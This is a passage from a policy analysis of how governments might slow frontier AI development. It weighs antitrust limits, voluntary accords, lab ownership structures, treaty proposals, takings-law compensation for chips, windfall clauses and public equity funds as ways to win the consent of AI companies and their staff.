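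The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, since lawyers may tell executives to stop discussing pacing with their rivals. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit set by law would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

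A lab that doesn't want to slow down can now also use the suit as an excuse, saying that its lawyers won't let it discuss the matter. The excuse doesn't justify refusing to slow down on its own or to support a law that would bind everyone.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined President Donald Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the Accord is not limited to future systems that surpass people.

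The six companies later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that, so the companies are supposed to hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

Neither commitment limits how fast a company can train its models. A future limit would need someone to verify it, and the auditors could help do that if they gained access to training records. OpenAI has accepted a voluntary form of the outside auditing that Bores accused it of resisting in state law, but a company can leave a voluntary scheme when it becomes expensive.

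### Who could decide to slow Anthropic down

At most listed companies, shareholders who disliked a costly slowdown could vote out the board. Anthropic's share structure, which it made public in October, makes that very difficult. It divides control among three groups:

| Group | What it controls | What it stands to lose from a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of most of the board | Nothing directly, since trustees may not directly hold company stock |
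| The seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else | Part of their personal shareholdings |
| Other shareholders | Less than half of that vote | Most of the fall in the company's value |

The trust has the most direct power to support a slowdown or insist on one, through the board, which oversees the chief executive. The founders could do less through their votes as shareholders, but several of them also run the company. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas* (2026) reports that they can give away their ordinary shares without losing the 50.1 percent. Their control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the special share. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

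This structure gives Anthropic's leaders more freedom than most executives have to accept a loss for the sake of safety, and just as much freedom to race. Investors still have influence because the company will need more of their money to meet its computing commitments. A government that wanted to buy Anthropic's consent to a transition would therefore have to satisfy both the people who have the votes and a different group that would bear most of the loss.

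### Binding rules or a protected lead

The labs' conduct fits two accounts. In one, they want to slow down but can't do so alone, so they are asking for rules that bind everyone. This explains why they paused only briefly, asked the government for help and abandoned promises to stop unilaterally. It also fits the fact that many signatories had little to gain from the statement. In the other, the labs want rules that keep competitors behind them. Critics suspect this whenever leading companies ask for regulation, because large companies can find rules easier to bear. A safety audit costing $50 million would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million.

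Some policies Anthropic wants would help it against rivals. Willison reports that Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A crackdown would slow developers who are catching up without restricting the leaders' own training. It could also keep dangerous abilities from spreading, so calling for it doesn't prove a selfish motive.

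The leaked bill does not fit the second account well, since it would have done little to slow Anthropic but also little to keep competitors out. Resistance to state audits fits neither account well, since a mandatory audit would bind rivals too. A simpler explanation for both the bill and the resistance is that the companies want as few binding rules as possible now and the option of a common limit later. This also fits OpenAI's record better than general hostility to slowing down does.

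One useful test of a leading lab's motives is whether it prefers a limit on capability or a limit on the rate of improvement. Suppose its models score 100 on some measure of capability and its rival's score 80. If no lab may go above 120, the rival can catch up completely. If every lab may instead improve by 10 percent a year, the rival stays a fifth behind for as long as the rule lasts. A lab that mainly wants to protect its lead should prefer the second rule.

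OpenAI's latest proposals are closer to the first. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits based on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would need new safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A ceiling would eventually erase any lead OpenAI had, which counts against the idea that it only wants protection, though a ceiling well above today's models would not restrict it for now.

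Better evidence would come from how labs act when a rule disadvantages them. If a lab supports the same limit both when it is ahead and when it is behind, it is probably not using the limit to protect its position. Investigators could also compare a company's public statements with the amendments its lobbyists request in private, and check whether it backs exemptions for small competitors. The most convincing evidence would be a lab signing a binding, government-supervised commitment to stop at a specified level of capability as soon as its main rivals agreed to do the same.

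## Proposals for AI developers' jobs, payments and ownership

Plans for slowing AI usually describe in detail what developers would have to stop doing, but only briefly what they would get in return, which could be a safety job, a payment for chips or a share of future profits. No government has yet turned any of these ideas into a working programme for AI, so much of their cost and effect has to be worked out from the plans.

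### Jobs for researchers after a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a ban that would end many capabilities jobs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can make it safe. Members would forbid training runs of more than a trillion trillion operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

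They would also forbid some research, because better methods let developers achieve more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of the permitted size could achieve what would now take 243 times as much computing.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes an international agency that would ban some work on training methods and AI chips and monitor the rest. Each country would punish violations. To check compliance, the agency could interview researchers, place auditors in organisations, and track the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted work.

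The treaty's articles don't provide jobs for AI researchers. The idea appears only in a note, which cites the ISTC as a precedent for tracking researchers and for using "incentives as a complement to penalties". The note doesn't specify who would pay, how much, for how long or for what work. Member countries would have to fund the agency that enforces the ban, but any money they gave it for safety research would be voluntary.

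The ISTC is a poor precedent for monitoring what researchers do, because its auditors could not see what scientists did on the days it did not pay for. It is more useful as a precedent for keeping in touch with them, since a researcher who reports to a safety institute every week would be easier to find than one who had left the field.

Safety jobs could also conflict with the ban, because some safety work makes models more capable and the draft restricts improvements to training methods that do this. The agency would have to decide which safety projects to allow before anyone could promise a researcher a job on one.

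A ban would make such jobs much easier to fill. A researcher who can earn $600,000 a year training larger models has little reason to accept half as much for safety work. If training larger models became illegal almost everywhere, the researcher's alternatives to safety work would be ordinary software jobs, early retirement or a secret project. AI researchers would then be in a position closer to that of Soviet physicists in 1993, though with far more savings.

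But a job offer has to reduce opposition before the ban passes, while researchers are still well paid. The commitment problem applies here too, so an employment contract signed in advance, with the money already in a trust, would be more convincing than a note in a treaty.

If countries enforced the ban well, most capabilities work would stop whether or not anyone offered the researchers jobs. The jobs would make a difference only if they helped get the ban passed, or kept people from working on secret projects or in countries outside the treaty. As with the ISTC, counting the people on the payroll would not show how many would otherwise have gone to work in those places.

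### What $1 million a year each would cost

The annotated draft treaty has no budget for jobs, but it estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If governments paid each of them $1 million a year to work on safety, it would cost $5 billion a year, or $50 billion over ten years. The ten-year total is less than 2 percent of the $3 trillion that large technology companies have committed to infrastructure.

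The comparison shows only that the sum is small next to the industry's plans. Governments could not spend the companies' $3 trillion on salaries.

More importantly, the $50 billion leaves out lost equity. If a transition halved Anthropic's share price, its employees' $270 billion in options and share awards would lose at least $135 billion in value. The loss at this one company would be nearly three times the cost of the whole ten-year programme.

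The cost also depends on whom the programme covers. The draft suggests that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. Paying 500 people $10 million a year each would cost the same $50 billion over ten years, and might remove more of the industry's expertise. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $700 billion over the same period.

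Without a ban, the labs could hire replacements. Suppose 30 percent of the 5,000 would have left capabilities research anyway, and the labs replaced 80 percent of the rest. The programme would then shrink capabilities research by only 700 people, at a cost of about $7.1 million a year for each of them.

### Buying chips under takings law

The draft treaty would require countries to move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sites that international inspectors can monitor. It suggests that the United States could do this under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which already lets the government take private property for public use, even if the owner does not want to sell, as long as it pays "just compensation".

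The owners would not have to agree, and taxpayers would pay. If the two sides disputed the price, a court would normally award fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time. Appraisers could estimate this from recent sales of similar chips, the cost of replacing the chips, or the income they earn.

For example, suppose a company buys 100,000 chips for $31,000 each, or $3.1 billion in total, and the government takes them two years later, when similar used chips sell for $12,000 each. The company would receive about $1.2 billion. It would probably get nothing for a model it had planned to train on them, because courts generally do not compensate owners for lost business profits when the government takes only their equipment.

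The timing of the ban could change the price of the chips. If the government banned large training runs first, the chips might be worth only what they could earn by running existing models. Owners would argue that the court should ignore a fall in value that the government had caused as part of the same plan. The government would reply that the ban was an ordinary safety rule and that it owed nothing for the lost value.

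American courts are much more likely to award owners compensation when the government takes their property than when it limits how they use it. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when the state banned alcohol. Courts have since accepted that a restriction can be severe enough to count as a taking. They usually consider how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action. A lab could argue that a training ban is a taking, but it could easily lose.

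Takings law would therefore compensate the owners of chips much more than the owners of labs. Most of Anthropic's market value depends on future growth, and it rents much of its computing power, so a cloud company might receive most of the payment for the chips Anthropic uses. Anthropic's shareholders would still have a strong reason to oppose the treaty.

The government could spend less by letting companies keep their chips but requiring them to move the chips to monitored sites. The draft would allow owners to continue selling access to existing models run there. Courts would probably also have to decide whether such an order counts as a taking.

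Whichever method a government used, inspectors could count the chips and check what they were running, which is far easier than checking what a researcher is thinking about. The payment would add little if the chips were nearly obsolete. It would also be hard to combine with a cut-off date, because a constitutional right to compensation would cover chips that a company bought after the government announced its plans. The company could still lose money if the chips' market price fell.

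### Sharing a windfall or helping a rival

Some proposals would change who profits from AI instead of paying developers to stop. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the *windfall clause*, under which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. If the promise applied to profits above 1 percent of the world's economic output, the threshold would be more than $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue was recently running at about $67 billion a year. A lab could sign without paying anything for years, and accountants could check what it owed, but the clause would not require it to stop any of its work.

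Giving away part of the prize does little to discourage rushing. In the share-swap example, being careful was worth 45 to a lab and rushing was worth 48. If a windfall clause sent half of the prize to charity no matter which lab won, being careful would be worth 22.5 and rushing 24, so the lab would still rush. The clause would help if the lab's leaders valued the money that went to charity, or if rushing cost so much that a smaller prize no longer justified it.

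In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of human work. The charter suggests that this might apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter names no outside judge of those chances or of the project's attitude to safety, and it leaves the terms to later agreements.

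A stake in the other project could make such a promise more attractive to shareholders. Suppose two labs are racing for a prize of 100. The leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. The leader's expected prize is 64 and the follower's is 16. If the follower stops and helps, the risk of disaster falls to 10 percent and the leader's expected prize rises to 90. Giving the follower's owners between 18 and 29 percent of the leader would leave both sides better off.

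Auditors could check that the follower had ended its large training runs. They would also have to watch the leader, because it could use the follower's chips and staff to go faster instead of more carefully.

### Bostrom's plan for worldwide shareholding

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that private companies develop AGI under government rules and that people and governments around the world be able to buy their shares. In one version there are several companies, as now. In another, governments help a single company to absorb or outpace the rest. Any one foreign country's government and citizens could together own a large part of that company, perhaps up to 20 percent.

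The host government could still delay a model, or halt development until the company met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes. To make that promise believable, the company could put data centres in several countries. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys that let a large enough group of them shut down its American data centres if the United States tried to seize the company.

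Bostrom expects current leaders, staff and investors to prefer this proposal to a government-run project, which is plausible because they would keep their shares and gain new buyers for them. He also hopes that foreign powers with a share in the profits would feel less need to race. But he says that promises to step aside for a competitor, like the one in OpenAI's charter, could complicate a stock market listing.

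Like ordinary lab shares, these shares would reward AI profits, not safety. Wide ownership could still make shareholders more cautious, since they would also suffer in a disaster. Suppose each shareholder would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 risk of death, and a slowdown would remove that risk but halve the share price. Someone with $5,000 of shares should vote for the slowdown, while someone with $10 million should vote against it. Small shareholders might greatly outnumber large ones, but the large ones could still outvote them because votes normally depend on the number of shares held.

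Protection against confiscation could also make a long pause harder. Investors might argue that a ten-year halt amounts to confiscation and demand payment. Bostrom's model would need to distinguish clearly between safety rules, which owners must accept, and seizures, for which they can claim compensation.

### Giving the public a share of the labs

In 2026 the idea of giving the American public a stake in AI companies attracted people with very different politics. *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches* (Stanford) names Sam Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders among those with proposals. In June, President Trump said that "pieces could be given to the American public" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). White House officials had discussed a plan with Altman under which OpenAI would donate shares to the government, and the returns might pay for a dividend to households.

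Quartz (2026) described a more specific version in July. Each major American AI company would put 5 percent of its equity into a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree, and Congress might have to pass a law.

Here the incumbents would pay the public, whereas compensation usually goes to incumbents. At the prices investors paid in November, 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $150 billion, or roughly $440 for each American. If the fund paid out 4 percent annually, each person would get about $18 a year, which is too little to make many voters defend the labs. But if a slowdown halved the share prices, the fund would lose $75 billion, so officials who had promised a growing dividend would have a new reason to avoid a slowdown.

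| Proposal | Who gives something up | What labs must stop | What holders or recipients profit from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Shareholders of an extremely profitable lab | Nothing | AI profits |
| OpenAI's charter promise | OpenAI's shareholders | Competing with a safer project that is close to success | Not specified |
| Open global investment | Investors, who pay for their shares | Whatever governments forbid | AI profits |
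| 5 percent public fund | Existing shareholders | Nothing | AI profits |

Labs might readily accept a public fund, since OpenAI helped design one. But a lab that gave up 5 percent of its shares would still bear most of the other 95 percent of any fall in its value, so its opposition to a slowdown would hardly change. The lab would also not have to cut any capabilities research, so there would be no reduction whose additionality anyone could measure.

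A government could change this by tying the shares to safety. Suppose Anthropic put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $87.5 billion, into a fund and could earn back a fifth of them each year by passing an outside safety audit. Passing each audit would then be worth $17.5 billion to Anthropic's shareholders. This would give them a financial stake in the shift to safety, but it would put enormous pressure on the auditors, and a weak test would return the shares without making anyone safer.

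*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes much harsher terms. The public would take over the companies, staff would give up their equity, and researchers would earn civil-service pay. In return, they could go back to developing AI safely in the public interest. Anyone who disliked the terms could leave. During a boom, many of the most valuable researchers probably would, and rival labs would hire them.

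The proposal applies only if investors turn against the companies, and so far investors have backed them. But after a crash, the companies' shares would be worth little and other labs might not be hiring. A government could then keep many of the staff with modest pay, much as the Soros grants kept scientists in research when their other options were poor.

### Antitrust limits on owning a rival

Two labs that wanted to reduce their rivalry by exchanging shares would run into antitrust law. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company from buying shares in another if this may substantially reduce competition. It exempts shares bought solely as an investment, but the labs' exchange might not qualify, because its purpose would be to change how they compete.

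A minority stake can be illegal. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company DuPont over its 23 percent stake in General Motors, which bought DuPont's paints and fabrics but did not compete with it directly. The two companies in the share-swap example were rivals, and they had to exchange about 19 percent of their shares before either did better by being careful.

A swap that discourages haste would tend to discourage other kinds of competition too. Suppose a customer who brings a lab $100 of profit moves to a rival and brings it the same amount. If the lab owns a fifth of the rival, it loses only $80 instead of $100. It then has less reason to rush out a risky model, but also less reason to cut its prices. Non-voting shares would have the same effect, because the incentive comes from sharing in the rival's profits.

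In the single-company version of his model, Bostrom suggests that the US government could waive antitrust enforcement. A promise not to enforce from the current administration would not stop private lawsuits, such as the one chatbot subscribers filed against the labs in September, or bind the next administration. Congress could give more protection with a law that allowed approved safety swaps but still banned agreements on prices.

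Investors can already own shares in several competing labs without any swap. Someone who holds shares in both Anthropic and Alphabet has less to gain when one beats the other. But these investors have limited influence, because a few insiders control Alphabet's votes and Anthropic's founders have their special share.

### What Plan A offers companies and staff

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing how it thinks governments should handle advanced AI. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the United States and China would locate almost all AI chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. Existing companies would keep training and selling models there, under a capability ceiling that the two governments raised together. In the mid-2030s the governments would hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts while researchers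 and AI systems worked on alignment.

The plan offers to let companies stay private and keep their customers, and to hold their rivals to the same limits. But companies would lose most of their secrecy. The plan's preferred version would make nearly all AI research public, so a leading lab could not keep its advantage by finding better algorithms.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* concedes that its proposed policies would "dramatically cut AI company profits" in the short run. It argues that profits would be higher later because an unrestricted race would probably kill everyone, including the shareholders.

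That argument works only on owners who already think the danger is very high. Suppose Plan A would cut a lab's value from 100 to 60 and leave a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that destroys the rest. The lab would then be worth 54 on average. To prefer the plan, owners who care only about that value would have to think racing carries a risk of catastrophe above 46 percent.

Most staff could keep their jobs, because the companies would continue to train models, but the plan includes no payment specifically for those who lose shares or a speciality. Like everyone else, they would receive a *citizen's dividend*, which in the scenario rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A researcher deciding today whether to support the plan could reasonably give this forecast little weight. A smaller benefit is that public research would let staff show their best work to new employers,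 which laid-off defence engineers often could not do.

Séb Krier, who works at an AI lab, objects that the plan would weaken property rights and that forced publication would remove the incentive to find better algorithms. His critics at the AI Futures Project reply that they want to weaken that incentive, because nobody can undo the discovery of a dangerous algorithm. This goal conflicts with the interests of some researchers, who have built their careers on finding new algorithms. Labs might also demand compensation in court. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause can protect trade secrets. Compensation for a secret training method would be much harder to calculate than compensation for a chip.

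The plan's demands on labs are negotiable. When a reader doubted that companies would accept so much openness, a defender of the plan answered that a weaker form, which would keep more research confidential, could also work. The plan also includes tradable permits, some of which a government could give to labs for free, as in the economists' model of a carbon limit.

Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments. In one episode, the American and Chinese presidents shout at and threaten each other until they agree on which research to ban. Their threats carry weight because each country can destroy the other's computing power. One of the planners replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited better ideas.

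The gap matters to investors as well as diplomats. An owner cannot easily value a data centre if its use depends on whether the two presidents fall into a dispute, and might want more compensation for agreeing to put chips there. If both governments kept to the deal, inspectors could check directly that no lab had exceeded the ceiling. Most of the slowdown would come from that ceiling, and the offer to companies would contribute mainly by making them less likely to block the agreement.

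### Whether it is fair to pay the people who raced

Many people will object to paying AI developers at all. The payments would reward people who joined a dangerous race, while those who refused to join, or took lower-paid safety jobs, got nothing. German and Spanish coal workers had much less money and had not chosen to work on something they thought might kill everyone. Taxpayers would also be giving money to some people far richer than themselves. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* rules out golden parachutes for executives and investors.

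The usual answer is that the payment buys safety rather than rewarding good conduct. If paying $50 billion prevented a disaster that no cheaper policy would prevent, refusing on principle would mostly hurt people who had never worked at a lab. Most developers also broke no laws, and governments encouraged many of them. In general, there is good reason not to punish people later for investments or work that followed the rules of the time.

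This answer justifies paying for a result, but not compensating everyone for everything they lose. A government could replace a new employee's unvested shares and offer a founder nothing. It could tax very large gains from AI and still hold companies liable for harm they had caused. It could also open its safety jobs to people who had never worked at a frontier lab, so that nobody would have to join one first to get a safety job.

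Replacing $1 million of lost shares for each of Anthropic's 2,500 least wealthy employees would cost $2.5 billion, which is modest by the industry's standards and easier to defend to the public. But these employees have much less power to block a transition than the founders and large investors, who have the weakest moral claim to compensation. If the founders and investors demanded full payment, a government might do better to overrule them and spend the money on the employees.
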